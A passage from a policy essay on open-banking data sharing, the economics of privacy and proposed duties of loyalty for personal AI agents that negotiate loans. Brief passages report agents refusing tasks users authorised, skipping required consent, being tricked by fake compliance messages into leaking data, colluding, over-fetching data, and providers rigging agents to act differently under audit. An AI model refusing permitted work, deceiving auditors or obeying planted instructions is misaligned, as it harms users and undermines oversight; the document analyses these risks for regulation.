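In the example, lenders earn no profit from what they learn. *Open Banking* (He, Huang and Zhou, 2022) models a market where they can. A traditional bank competes with a fintech lender, a newer company that relies on software to judge borrowers. Good borrowers always repay and bad ones never do. Each lender runs its own test, which passes every good borrower and catches some of the bad ones. The lenders then make offers at the same time, and the borrower takes the cheaper one.

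The bank can see borrowers' accounts, so it catches more bad borrowers than the fintech does, but the fintech catches more than the bank once it has the shared data. Borrowers decide whether to share, and both lenders can see who did. Some borrowers care so much about privacy that they never share.

A lender that wins a customer has to worry that it won because its rival's test found a problem. This is known as the winner's curse, and it is worse for the lender with the weaker test. That lender therefore makes fewer offers, even to people who pass, which lets the stronger one charge more. The stronger lender's expected profit per borrower is

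(x_s − x_w) / (1 + τ)

where x_s and x_w are the shares of bad borrowers that the stronger and weaker lenders catch, and τ is the number of good borrowers for each bad one. So sharing tends to help good borrowers when it narrows the gap between the lenders, and can hurt them when it puts the fintech far ahead.

The table applies the model's formulas to a market with ten good borrowers for each bad one and a maximum interest rate of 36%, where 2% of borrowers never share their data. The bank catches 40% of bad borrowers, and the fintech catches 35% without the data.

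| Outcome | No sharing | Data lets the fintech catch 45% | Data lets the fintech catch 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate for a good borrower who shares | 8.9% | 8.2% | 9.3% |
| Average rate for a good borrower who never shares | 8.9% | 20.5% | 35.9% |
| Chance that a bad borrower gets a loan | 84% | 80% | 62% |

In the last column, everyone is worse off than before, although nobody had to share their data. Of the 1,100 borrowers, only 20 good ones and about 11 bad ones don't share. Because so many in this group are bad, lenders charge them all nearly the maximum, so a good borrower still shares to avoid being grouped with them.

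In this model, good borrowers who never share their data usually end up worse off than before, and never better off. The outcome in which everyone loses is more likely when few people are privacy-conscious. He et al. also found that this outcome disappears if several fintechs of similar ability compete, so it depends on one lender getting far ahead of the rest.

Personal agents could make withholding data more damaging. At present, a borrower may not share her data because she hasn't heard of the option or finds the forms too difficult. If agents handle the forms and share data whenever doing so benefits the borrower, lenders will have fewer innocent explanations for a refusal.

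### What one person's data reveals about others

The shopkeeper's statements list payments to her doctor, her landlord and her brother, and nobody asks these people for consent. Her data can also reveal things about people it doesn't mention. VoxEU's *Can we have too much data* cites Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data through a Facebook app with about 270,000 users and inferred detailed information about more than 50 million people. The app could directly access some data about its users' contacts, but a firm can also make such inferences from statistical patterns alone.

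In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) use an example with two people to explain how one person's disclosure lowers the price of data. In a version with numbers, two shopkeepers run similar shops on the same street, and a firm values full information about each at 100 rupees. The first shopkeeper values her privacy at 50 rupees and the second at 300. The correlation between their data is 0.9, so either shop's data removes 81% (0.9 squared) of the firm's uncertainty about the other.

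If the first shopkeeper sells her data, the second has only 19% of her privacy left to protect and will accept 57 rupees. But once the second sells, the first is in the same position and will accept 9.50. In general, if the other person sells, the lowest price a user will accept is

v(1 − ρ²)

where v is the value she puts on her privacy and ρ is the correlation. The firm pays 66.50 rupees for information worth 200 to it, and the shopkeepers lose privacy that they value at 350. When the correlation is close to 1, the price is close to zero, however much they care.

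A low price is therefore poor evidence that people don't value privacy, and the sale can do more harm than good overall, as it does here. If the second shopkeeper valued her privacy at less than 100 rupees, the sale would be efficient, but most of the gain would still go to the firm. Acemoglu and colleagues found that competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse.

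The low prices depend on each shopkeeper expecting the other to sell. If each expected the other to refuse, the first would want 50 rupees and the second 300. The model assumes that when both outcomes are possible, the firm gets the one it prefers.

The effect grows with the number of people. In Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, a platform buys data from consumers and resells it to a company that uses it to set prices. The platform has to compensate each consumer only for the harm that her own data adds to everyone else's. When all the data goes to the company and back to the consumers, the payment to each person is

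(3/8) × [G(everyone's data) − G(everyone's data but hers)]

where G is the share of the variation in what people are willing to pay that the data explains. Suppose everyone has the same underlying taste and one person's data explains half of this variation. Data from N people then explains N/(N + 1) of it. With 100 people, each receives 1/5,050 of what a single person would get alone. All 100 together receive about 2% of that amount.

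Other people's data can also help you. Drivers who share their location help others avoid traffic. Bergemann and colleagues give the example of patients who have different needs but share a mistaken view of a treatment's risks. Each can use the others' data to correct for the shared mistake and better judge her own need.

In the shopkeeper's case, a lender that has seen the statements of 50,000 small shops may be able to estimate her turnover from her trade, her street and the size of the loan. It will then offer her agent little in return for another eight months of statements. Refusing also protects her less than if other shops had kept their statements private, and her agent can't fix either problem by bargaining harder.

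### Who got better loans

The best evidence on credit comes from a British scheme for companies with a turnover below £25 million. From 2017, nine large banks had to share such a company's account data with other lenders if the company agreed. *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (Babina, Bahaj and colleagues, 2024) uses the limit to compare companies on either side of it, with turnovers between £10 million and £40 million.

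Being eligible raised a company's chance of borrowing from a new lender in a given year by about 1.4 percentage points, or about a quarter of the 5.3% average. The effect appeared only among customers of the nine banks, and most of the new lenders were non-banks. Interest costs also fell for eligible companies that started borrowing from non-banks.

But the researchers found gains only for companies that had borrowed before, which is disappointing for a policy meant to widen access. Even the smallest companies in the comparison were far larger than a typical shop. The study measured the effect of being eligible, so it doesn't show whether eligible companies that refused to share paid more.

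Babina and colleagues estimated who gains and who loses using a model that, unlike that of He and colleagues, allowed new lenders to enter the market when data became available. With British attitudes to privacy, even the riskiest borrowers gained, because the extra competition and choice outweighed the harm of having a refusal to share held against them. But if people's reluctance to share fell below about 85% of the estimated British level, some borrowers lost. The estimate combines British survey data with figures for American mortgages, so the exact threshold means little. Still, agents that make people more willing to share would move the market closer to the point where some borrowers lose.

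In the same model, outcomes are better when firms use the data for advice instead of lending decisions. A firm that offers a budgeting app has no reason to infer anything bad about people who don't share, and those people still benefit from having more apps to choose from.

Nam's *Open Banking and Customer Data Sharing* covers more than 2.3 million applications to a German online lender between 2018 and 2022, in which borrowers chose for themselves whether to share their account data. Those who shared were up to 11.7 percentage points more likely to get a loan than similar applicants who didn't, and paid up to 2.2 percentage points less interest. The results were consistent for people who applied first without sharing their data and then again with it.

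Applicants with the worst credit scores were about 30% more likely to share than those with the best. Credit scores are least accurate at the bottom of the scale, so a reliable person with a poor score has the most to gain from sharing more data. Among borrowers who looked alike on paper, those who shared defaulted less often, which fits the unravelling example. Nam reports that not sharing had a "negative yet modest" effect on loan approval, which suggests that unravelling had begun but hadn't gone far. The study also found little sign that the lender used the data to charge people more than their risk justified.

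Evidence from India is less direct. In *Open Banking and Digital Payments*, Alok, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found that the spread of the payment network UPI increased lending, including to people with poor credit records or none. In another version of the study, they name customers' sharing of digital data as one of several reasons. But UPI is separate from the account aggregators. PropNewsTime reports that about one in ten Indian personal loans now involves an aggregator, which shows how widely lenders use the aggregator network but not whether borrowers do better. No published study seems to isolate the aggregators' effect on who gets a loan or what the loan costs.

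When CGAP first surveyed borrowers in India in 2023–24, lenders probably did not yet find it suspicious if someone refused to share data. Only 29% of recent loan applicants recalled being offered the option to share through an aggregator, and 10% recalled doing so. By the late 2024 survey, 21% recalled sharing. If that figure keeps rising, lenders will have more reason to ask why someone declined.

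### Limiting what firms may ask

The simplest way to stop lenders from drawing conclusions about missing data is to forbid them to ask for it. If India's network capped requests at six months of statements, a lender could infer nothing from the shopkeeper's missing eight months, because no applicant could supply them. The cap would also reduce what the lender could learn about her from other shops. It would have to cover uploaded statements too, or safe borrowers could send the older months by email.

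A cap on data sharing hurts borrowers who could have used the extra data to show they were low-risk. In the example with three types of borrower, a complete ban means the safest pay 6% when they could have paid 2%. If that drives them away, the others pay more as well. A cap therefore works best for data that reveals a lot about people but adds little to the lender's prediction. Only lenders can test which data that is, so a regulator would have to require them to run the tests and publish the results.

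The case for limits is stronger where people can't easily go without the service. Babina and colleagues mention that landlords increasingly use bank data to screen tenants, and that people who won't share it risk losing access to basic housing.

A regulator could also forbid lenders from penalising a refusal, but this would be hard to enforce. If people who refuse default more often, a lender can charge them more without using the refusal as an explicit factor. Hiding the refusal works better where possible. Sahamati's rule against telling lenders which accounts an aggregator has found does this, because a lender then can't be sure that the shopkeeper left one out.

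### Agreeing on common terms

Providers of personal agents could instead agree on minimum terms, such as never offering more than six months of statements. But the safest borrowers gain by breaking the agreement, which costs each of them four percentage points in the example. An agent loyal to such a user ought to break it.

Users might accept the restriction before they know which type they will be. Someone with an equal chance of being each type would pay 6% on average whether or not everyone shares, so she loses nothing by agreeing to keep everyone's data private. But most people who apply for a loan already have some idea of how their accounts look, so minimum terms would probably need the force of law, which would make them much the same as a cap on requests.

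### One intermediary for many users

An intermediary that bargained for many users at once could do more to raise the low price of data. Suppose the second shopkeeper in the earlier example valued her privacy at 100 rupees instead of 300. The firm could buy both sets of data for 28.50 rupees by dealing with the two shopkeepers separately. A joint representative would refuse anything below 150 rupees, the full value of their privacy, and the firm would pay up to 200. With the original value of 300, the representative would refuse to sell, which would be the right decision for the two together.

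Acemoglu and colleagues propose a different role for an intermediary. Users would send it their data, and it would remove the part that reveals something about other people before passing on the rest. Anonymising the data wouldn't achieve this, because it hides who supplied the data but leaves the patterns that apply to everyone else. But the firm often needs those patterns. In the example with two shopkeepers, removing everything that points to the second would leave the firm with only 19% of what it wanted to know about the first.

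The intermediary would also have to read and compare everyone's data, so it couldn't be data-blind. VoxEU leaves open how to ensure that people could trust the intermediary.

Taxes would avoid this problem. Taxing each transaction by the amount of harm it does to other people would in theory produce the best outcome, but no tax office could calculate that amount. A uniform tax is practical but helps only under some conditions. India's fee per fetch affects lenders in a similar way, but the money goes to companies that gain from more sharing.

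### Power over members

A body that represented millions of shopkeepers would be powerful and might use that power against them. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, a platform with no competitors ends up capturing the whole value of the data as the number of consumers grows. A data union with a monopoly would have the same opportunity unless its members controlled it.

An intermediary could also profit from people's fear of looking risky. In a 1999 model by the economist Alessandro Lizzeri, an intermediary sells certificates of quality. In the example of the three types of borrower, it would certify everyone who pays, without distinguishing between them, so a certified borrower would get the average rate of 6%. Lenders would assume that anyone without a certificate is the riskiest type and charge 10%. The intermediary could therefore charge a fee worth four percentage points, and everyone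 would end up paying 10% including the fee, instead of the 6% they paid before.

Members' interests would conflict even if the body were managed honestly. Safe borrowers want to show their records, risky borrowers want nobody to show theirs, and people differ in how much they would give up for a lower rate. A body that negotiates one set of terms has to favour some members over others. Its position is close to that of the solicitor in *Mothew*, who had two clients with different interests. Letting members leave freely gives some protection, but the safest borrowers have the most reason to leave, and when they do, the terms get worse for those who stay.

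Joint bargaining may also be illegal. Competition law generally forbids rival companies from agreeing on prices or terms, and providers that jointly refused to offer more than six months of statements could violate it. Workers' unions are exempt in many countries because a single worker has little power against an employer. A borrower could make the same argument about a lender, but lawmakers would have to decide how far to extend the exemption. Providers could use an agreement on privacy terms to hide an agreement on their own fees, or to shut out a new agent that offered users a different deal.

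Software agents might also coordinate without being told to. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) lists collusion as one way that markets could fail when agents negotiate licences for creative work. It proposes legal rules, technical protocols and an institution to supervise the agents. Lenders' agents could collude too, probably more easily than borrowers' agents, because there are far fewer lenders than borrowers.

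One possible model is Australia's exemption for small businesses, which since 2021 has allowed those with a turnover below A$10 million to bargain collectively with customers and suppliers after filing a short notice with the competition regulator. The exemption doesn't cover collective boycotts. That would seriously limit a group of shopkeepers bargaining over data, because their main threat is to refuse together to share it.

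## Legal duties of loyalty and their enforcement

The shopkeeper depends on a company that could profit from serving her badly, whether she bargains alone or through a body that represents thousands of shops. The law does not clearly require the provider of a personal agent to put her interests first, but American lawyers and legislators have begun to propose a duty of loyalty that would.

### Why agency law probably does not bind the provider

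In American law, agency is a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control, and it carries a duty of loyalty. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), explains why a user's relationship with a personal AI agent probably doesn't qualify. The software can't be an agent in the legal sense, because the law treats it as a tool of the person using it. The company behind it probably isn't one either, because an agent's principal must directly control what the agent does.

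The conflict of interest comes from the provider's decisions about how to train the model, which lenders to sign deals with and what to put in the system prompt. The shopkeeper can't direct those decisions, although she can tell her software to offer six months of statements.

A court might take a different view of a provider that promised to negotiate for a user, since the brief accepts that such a company plays much the same role as a traditional agent. But Greenwood surveyed the consumer terms of four large providers, and none of those providers accepted fiduciary duties.

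The user may have to honour agreements her software makes. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that allows the two sides' "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms. It is unclear how courts would apply this to an agent that misread its instructions, but the law covers the user's obligations much more fully than the provider's.

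Consumer law fills part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer regulator, can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. Its 2024 cases against AI companies, such as DoNotPay with its "robot lawyer", concerned exaggerated marketing. Genasci Smith and colleagues think conflicts of interest could also support a claim of unfairness. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. Small losses to many people can count as substantial harm, and consumers can't reasonably avoid losses they can't see, so hidden steering may already be illegal. The FTC has not yet tested this argument in a case about an AI agent.

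### The Stanford proposal

The brief asks Congress to create a duty of loyalty by statute. The duty would fall on developers, who train the models, and deployers, who offer agents to users. They would have to:

- disclose any commercial relationship, such as a referral fee, that could influence the agent's decisions;
- keep the agent from steering users towards the company's own or its partners' products in ways that materially undermine users' interests;
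- use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to another use;
- get her explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions, or in sensitive areas that the law would define, such as financial services.

The brief concedes that disclosure doesn't solve the problem, because the user may never see the options her agent rejected. Disclosure might be more useful to an auditor, who would know which loans to compare after learning that lender B pays a commission.

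The word "materially" weakens the rule on steering. A loss of 50 rupees would hardly be material to any single user, even if the provider earned an 800-rupee commission each time. The brief is stricter about data. It compares a provider that exploits users' data to a lawyer who trades shares on a client's secrets, who commits a breach even if the client loses nothing. The same reasoning seems to apply to steering, since Lange's self-interested trustee breaches fiduciary law whether or not her investment succeeds.

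The consent rule doesn't require approval for every step, because that would defeat the purpose of having an agent. For bank statements in India, the rule would add little, since the aggregator already has to ask the shopkeeper for consent. It would matter more when the agent accepts a loan or tells the lender something sensitive in conversation. Providers couldn't rely on instructing the model to ask, since the agents in Liu's tests often failed to ask when told to. Code that blocks the action until the shopkeeper approves it would be more reliable.

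Congress would impose the duty first in healthcare and finance. The duty would apply only when an agent acts with delegated authority, and only to the delegated task. The brief takes this limit from the American pensions law of 1974, which makes a company a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. The limit keeps the duty manageable but leaves a gap. If the shopkeeper asks a chatbot which loan is best and then fills in the application herself, she has arguably delegated nothing. The sponsored recommendations that Wu and colleagues tested could fall outside the duty for the same reason.

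### Duties that users could not sign away

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill with similar aims, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051), in the U.S. Senate on 21 July 2026. It builds on a discussion draft of the same title that his office released on 29 June. Warner's July summary, *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), says an agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards "must behave in a fiduciary-like manner".

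According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill would require agents to protect users' data, avoid self-dealing and foreseeable harm, follow users' instructions and expectations, keep records, and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It would also bar them from using the data for advertising, behavioural profiling or unrelated commercial purposes.

The June draft would bar users from waiving these duties by contract, by terms of service or by "any form of user consent". The shopkeeper therefore couldn't let the provider sell her data in return for a free agent. The Stanford proposal would allow this with her informed consent. The ban is paternalistic, but if users could waive the duties, they would probably do so when they signed up. When allowed to, nearly all the parents who failed Ma and colleagues' quiz consented anyway.

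The draft's central sentence forbids conduct that will "benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user", using the bill's term for a personal agent. Read literally, this does not cover a commission, which benefits the provider rather than the software, though a court would probably see what the sentence was meant to cover. Genasci Smith and colleagues also warn that nobody can enforce a duty placed on software, because software has no assets. The draft partly answers this by requiring the provider to take reasonable measures to ensure that its agents comply, and by holding it responsible for "a pattern or practice" of violations, although one bad loan may not amount to a pattern.

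The same sentence does not ban commissions. If two loans cost the shopkeeper the same, her agent could choose the one that pays its provider a commission, because she would lose nothing.

### What platforms would have to accept

In return for these duties, registered agents would gain access to large platforms, which would have to let users delegate to them and give them an interface on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A platform with its own agent would have to offer competing agents functionally equivalent access. The June draft defines a large platform as one with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. It also forbids changing the terms of use to exclude agents unreasonably, which would weaken Amazon's contract argument against Meta's agent Muse.

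Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and act as if they were the user, which is roughly how Perplexity's Comet works. Under the bill, agents would instead use a separate channel where the platform can identify each one and impose security conditions. That would help with the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity.

A platform could still refuse an agent that was unregistered, repeatedly helped fraud or fell short of its security standards. Under the draft, a platform that refused an agent on security grounds would have to report its reasons to the FTC. The provider would have 14 days to fix the problem and could appeal.

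The draft also lets platforms charge for use above a reasonable threshold. The charge must be proportional to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access, and a provider can ask the FTC to review it. Providers may charge their users.

The right of access would be of limited use to someone in the shopkeeper's position, because few lenders have 50 million customers and the draft gives an agent no more access than the user has. A lender that offers borrowers only a standard form, with no discussion, could offer their agents the same.

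### Registration and certifiers

Under the draft, a provider would have to register with the FTC before its agents could use these interfaces. The FTC could accept the provider's own statement that it complies, and the FTC or a recognised certifier would have 180 days to evaluate the registration. An agent could apparently negotiate for users throughout that period. People who run an agent for themselves also count as providers, so a hobbyist might have to register.

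Certifiers would publish standards and periodically check agents against them. A certificate would create a presumption that the provider complies, which the FTC would have to rebut. To keep certifiers independent, the draft excludes any that a single provider or platform owns or controls, or that gets most of its revenue from one. A certifier with three clients, each supplying a third of its income, would still qualify despite depending heavily on each of them.

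Polluting factories in Gujarat, India, had to hire private auditors, whom they chose and paid themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year trial in which some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The FTC could try the same arrangement with certifiers. The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that random assignment would be enough without the rechecks.

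The FTC could also deregister a provider that broke its duties. This would be a credible threat to a small company, but the FTC might hesitate to deregister one with 30 million users, because they would all lose the agent they relied on.

The bill is unlikely to pass. The official record lists no cosponsor, and there is no public sign of a hearing or vote since the bill went to the Senate's commerce committee. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

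### Whether a technology company can be loyal

The idea of imposing a fiduciary duty on technology companies predates AI agents. Jack Balkin, a Yale law professor, argued in the 2010s that companies such as Facebook should be "information fiduciaries" because, like doctors, they learn a great deal about people who depend on them. Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Khan later chaired the FTC, which would enforce Warner's bill.

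Khan and Pozen argued that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, so a duty to users would leave them with conflicting obligations. Balkin replied that directors must obey the law even when it costs shareholders money, so a statute would settle which duty came first. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that companies in healthcare and finance already balance duties to patients and clients against duties to shareholders. Balkin's reply seems right as a matter of law, but shareholders would still have a say in executives' pay and users wouldn't, so executives would still be tempted to favor shareholders.

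Khan and Pozen's objection based on the business model is harder to answer. A doctor earns money by treating patients, but Facebook earns it by holding users' attention and selling advertisers access to it. Such a company could hardly put its users first without giving up its main source of income. Khan and Pozen therefore expected the duty to be interpreted weakly and to forbid only flagrant abuses. Balkin accepted that some companies would have to change how they made money, and saw this as a purpose of the duty.

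This objection applies to some personal agents more than others. A provider that charges the shopkeeper a subscription to negotiate for her makes money much as a solicitor does. One that relies on advertising or commissions is in Facebook's position, and in some ways a worse one, because it makes decisions for her as well as showing her things.

Khan and Pozen also feared that talk of fiduciaries would distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as breaking companies up or banning some kinds of advertising. That concern applies less to Warner's bill, because it combines the duty with a right to bring a competing agent onto the largest platforms. The Tech Policy Press article *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* suggests that "truly independent" agents could become a counterweight to those platforms by helping people find better deals and avoid manipulative designs.

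A duty of loyalty is vague. A shopkeeper may want both a cheap loan and privacy, and a provider could defend almost any tradeoff between the two as a good-faith judgment. Trust law deals with this problem by forbidding conflicts of interest, so courts need not decide whether each investment was wise. Similarly, a ban on keeping commissions would be easier to enforce than a rule that providers must not let commissions influence them.

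### What it would cost services that are free

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects the bill to strain businesses that depend on profiling and targeted advertising, and to push providers towards subscriptions, flat fees or sponsorship by employers. This already matters in practice, because OpenAI began testing advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. The bill would still allow advertisements that are not based on anything the user has typed, but advertisers pay much less for those.

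If free agents disappeared, the people who could least afford a subscription would have to negotiate with the lender's agent on their own. Even the biased agent that chose the 10,600-rupee loan would have saved the shopkeeper 1,400 rupees if she would otherwise have accepted one that cost 12,000. Britain's experience after it banned commissions on investment advice suggests that this risk is real.

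But an agent that is free to use can still be loyal. Suppose the provider passes 700 rupees of its 800-rupee commission on to the shopkeeper. Loan B then costs the shopkeeper 9,900 rupees, which makes it the best choice, and the provider still earns 100. The bill would allow this. The provider would earn less than if it kept the whole commission, and a provider that now also sells users' data would lose that income entirely.

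### Who pays for an honest mistake

An agent can also cause harm when nobody stands to gain. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who tells her agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than she expected. The bill does not allocate the loss among the user, the hotel, the platform and the provider, or specify when an agent can legally bind its user. The draft calls for a group of government agencies to propose ways to prevent harm "to businesses and the Government" from agents' mistakes or misuse, but not harm to users.

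The duty to act with ordinary prudence might help users. A human assistant who gave a stranger a client's passport number because of a fake compliance message would surely be careless, and such tricks often worked on the models in Liu's tests. By that standard, many agents would routinely break the duty. But the June draft lets users complain to the FTC without giving them a right to sue, and a fine would not necessarily compensate anyone for their loss.

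Other American proposals focus on lawsuits. Republican Senator Josh Hawley held a hearing on 30 September to promote a coming bill that would make technology firms liable for attacks by AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A House Democrat's draft would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports. In the EU, new product liability rules that cover software apply from 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation under them for injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not for a purely financial loss, such as an overpriced loan.

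If providers had to pay for every bad outcome, they would train their agents to refuse anything risky. In Greenwood's tests, an agent already refused tasks the user had authorised. A strict rule against conflicts of interest does not have this effect, because a provider can comply by not taking the money that creates the conflict. This is a reason to punish disloyalty strictly but to punish carelessness only when the provider has fallen below a reasonable standard, which is roughly the distinction the court drew in *Mothew*.

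### How anyone would notice a breach

A borrower whose agent chose the loan that carried a commission sees a loan on acceptable terms, so she has no reason to complain. If she did sue, she would recover only 600 rupees. Genasci Smith and colleagues conclude from similar reasoning that private lawsuits could not enforce the duty on their own. Someone else would have to look for breaches, and the available methods detect different kinds.

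| Method | Could find | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of what the agent did | Data sent without permission, deals beyond the user's limit | Offers the agent never looked for |
| Tests with and without a commission | Recommendations that follow the money | Secret deals, and agents that behave better under test |
| Certification | Weak safeguards | Changes made after the assessment |
| Users' complaints | Failures the user can see | A slightly worse loan |
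| Incident reports from providers | Accidents | Steering that the provider intended |

The draft requires real-time records of "actions taken on the user's behalf", which the user can ask to see. Ignoring loan A is arguably not an action, so the record might contain only loan B. A better rule would require the log to list every offer the agent received, with its cost to the user and the commission attached. An auditor could then spot the missing 600 rupees without repeating the negotiation. The log would still omit any lender the agent never approached.

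The bill tells the National Institute of Standards and Technology to find or write standards for verifying an agent's identity and authority, including standards for auditable records. Genasci Smith and colleagues also point out that the bill doesn't require providers to adopt these standards. They suggest making full compliance with the standard for verifying delegated authority a condition of registration.

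Testing is the most promising way to detect steering, but a slight bias takes many trials to find. Suppose an agent picks the worse of two loans 10% of the time when that loan carries no commission and 12% when it does. A tester would need about 3,800 trials of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. That is far more loans than any borrower takes out, but a laboratory could run the trials cheaply.

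A provider might cheat to pass an audit, though. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. A provider could cheat more easily, by removing a sponsor's instructions from any account it believed an auditor was using. Testers would therefore need to use ordinary accounts, and the regulator would need the power to inspect the system prompts that real users' agents received.

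A certificate that rests on such tests also goes out of date quickly. Adding one sentence to a system prompt can change what an agent recommends, so a provider could earn a certificate, then sign a deal with a lender and change the prompt to favor that lender. Certifiers could address this by retesting agents at random times during the year and requiring providers to report each new commercial deal.

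The Stanford brief proposes that providers send the FTC incident reports on unauthorised actions, financial damage and major departures from users' instructions, with deadlines that depend on severity. One of its examples is an agent that books a costly partner hotel. A provider would probably report such a booking if a bug caused it, but not if it had designed the agent to favour that hotel, because it would then regard the booking as a success.

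### What Indian supervision would add

India's central bank can inspect an aggregator or demand figures from it at any time, without waiting for a complaint, whereas the FTC usually begins with evidence that something has gone wrong. The June draft would require the FTC to assess compliance regularly but contains little detail on how. An inspector with the Indian powers could ask a provider for a year of recommendations and the commission on each, then run paired tests on any that looked suspicious. Those powers currently cover aggregators and lenders, but not every company that offers a personal agent.

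Complaints have the same weakness in India as elsewhere, and it isn't clear who would hear an appeal against an aggregator. The central bank's 2021 ombudsman scheme covered non-deposit-taking finance companies only if they dealt with customers and had assets of at least 1 billion rupees. A company that only carries data can operate with far fewer assets, so its customers might have had to use the central bank's general complaints office.

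Self-regulation has worked better at preventing breaches than at punishing them. In August 2024 the central bank published a framework for recognising a self-regulatory body for the account aggregator network. Sahamati's code has no penalties, and it depends on fees from the firms it would have to discipline. But its caps on requests protect the shopkeeper without anyone having to prove bad intent. The same approach could work for a few simple rules about agents, such as blocking any offer that lacks a commission field, but it would not help in judging whether a bargain was good.

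The Data Protection Board will be able to impose the largest fines, but only on companies covered by the data protection act. It could fine a consent manager up to 500 million rupees for breaching its duties. The money goes to the government, so a user who lost out would get none of it. The act also allows a fine of up to 10,000 rupees for a false or frivolous complaint, which may deter a user who suspects her consent manager favoured a lender but can't see the evidence. Consent managers must also audit themselves and report the results to the Board, once it has members.

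### Penalties so far

No published case appears to show an Indian regulator fining an aggregator for favouring its owner or a lender over a customer. No regulator appears to have fined a provider because its AI agent did so, either. These companies may have behaved well, or nobody may have run the checks that would detect such favouritism. Older cases about comparison websites and automated investment advice give a better idea of what enforcement can achieve.

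In 2020 the student-loan comparison site LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 after the FTC alleged that it sold positions in rankings it had described as objective. In 2022 Credit Karma, which recommends credit cards and loans, agreed to pay $3 million after the FTC alleged that it had told people they were "pre-approved" for cards when almost a third of those who applied were turned down. The company had tested the wording and found that it attracted more clicks than a more accurate version. Both cases depended on false statements, so a site that made no promise about its rankings would have been harder to prosecute. A duty of loyalty would apply to such a site even without a false statement.

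The nearest precedent for a disloyal agent is an automated investment adviser run by Charles Schwab, an American broker. The service charged no advisory fee, but it kept between 6% and 29% of each client's portfolio in cash, which Schwab's own bank earned money by lending out. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that Schwab had told clients the cash level came from a disciplined investment method, although its own analysis showed that the cash would leave them worse off in most market conditions. In 2022 Schwab agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the findings.

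Schwab's adviser owed its clients a fiduciary duty, a regulator could inspect it, and clients could see exactly how much cash they held. The misleading statements still ran from 2015 to 2018, and the penalty came four years after they ended. Users of a personal agent would be able to see much less than those clients could.

The size of the fine matters as much as the chance of getting caught. The June draft would count each affected user as a separate violation, and the FTC can seek up to about $53,000 for each one. If a provider earned $9 by steering a user, that maximum would deter it even if it expected to be caught only once in 5,000 times. But regulators rarely get close to the maximum. A provider that steered a million users would earn $9 million, and would still be $6 million ahead after a $3 million settlement like Credit Karma's. Schwab had to give up about $52 million in profits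 and interest and pay a further $135 million penalty, which is much closer to making disloyalty unprofitable.

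## How an AI agent can be added to a data-sharing network

People can trust an Indian account aggregator with their bank statements partly because it can't read them, but a personal agent usually has to read them to choose which ones to offer. Suppose the shopkeeper sells sweets and earns much of her year's income around Diwali. If she applies for a loan in August, the last six months of statements cover only her slow season, and an agent that offered only those would make the shop look weaker than it is. An agent that had read further back could offer the festival months too.

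Software can make some decisions without reading the statements. It can turn down a request for 24 months of them because other lenders accept six, or refuse daily updates because she has ruled them out. A data-blind intermediary could apply these rules too, but it can't work out which months support her application or what an extra month would reveal about her health.

The aggregator can't solve this by offering its own agent, because the Reserve Bank of India bars it from other business and from keeping the data. The agent therefore has to sit outside the aggregator.

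### Making the provider a data user

The agent's provider could receive the statements through an aggregator, as a lender does. Only firms overseen by a financial regulator can be data users, so an AI company would need a licence or a licensed partner. Registered investment advisers might be suitable partners, since IANS lists them among the firms that already use the network to show customers all their finances together. A bank would also qualify, but its agent would often be negotiating with the bank itself or its competitors.

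Under this arrangement, a regulator could inspect the provider, and the network's caps would limit how much data the agent collects. *Agentic AI, Open Finance, & Technical Standards* (2026), from FDX, the industry body that writes North American data-sharing standards, gives an example of why caps matter. An agent with permission to read an account starts fetching the full history every five minutes instead of once a day. Each request is valid, so a bank that checks them one at a time may not notice the increase.

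But agents don't fit well into a system that ties each permission to one purpose. FDX imagines a user who gives an assistant access to her checking account for budgeting, then asks it whether she is paying too much for insurance. To answer, the assistant needs data that her permission doesn't cover. India's rule of one purpose per consent artefact would make her approve a new request, which protects her but becomes tiresome if her questions change every day. FDX warns that agents may respond by logging in with users' passwords again.

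A licensed provider might also send the statements to another company that runs the language model. That company may have no contract with the bank and not belong to the network, so the rules that bind the provider don't apply to it. FDX prefers designs that send the model only a narrow question, such as which category a merchant code belongs to, or that run the model on the user's own device. Narrow questions should work well for sorting payments but are probably less suited to bargaining, where the agent may need to notice something nobody thought to ask about.

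### Letting the customer pass on her own data

The shopkeeper could instead get her data herself and give it to whichever assistant she likes. This is the easiest arrangement to set up, and companies already offer versions of it.

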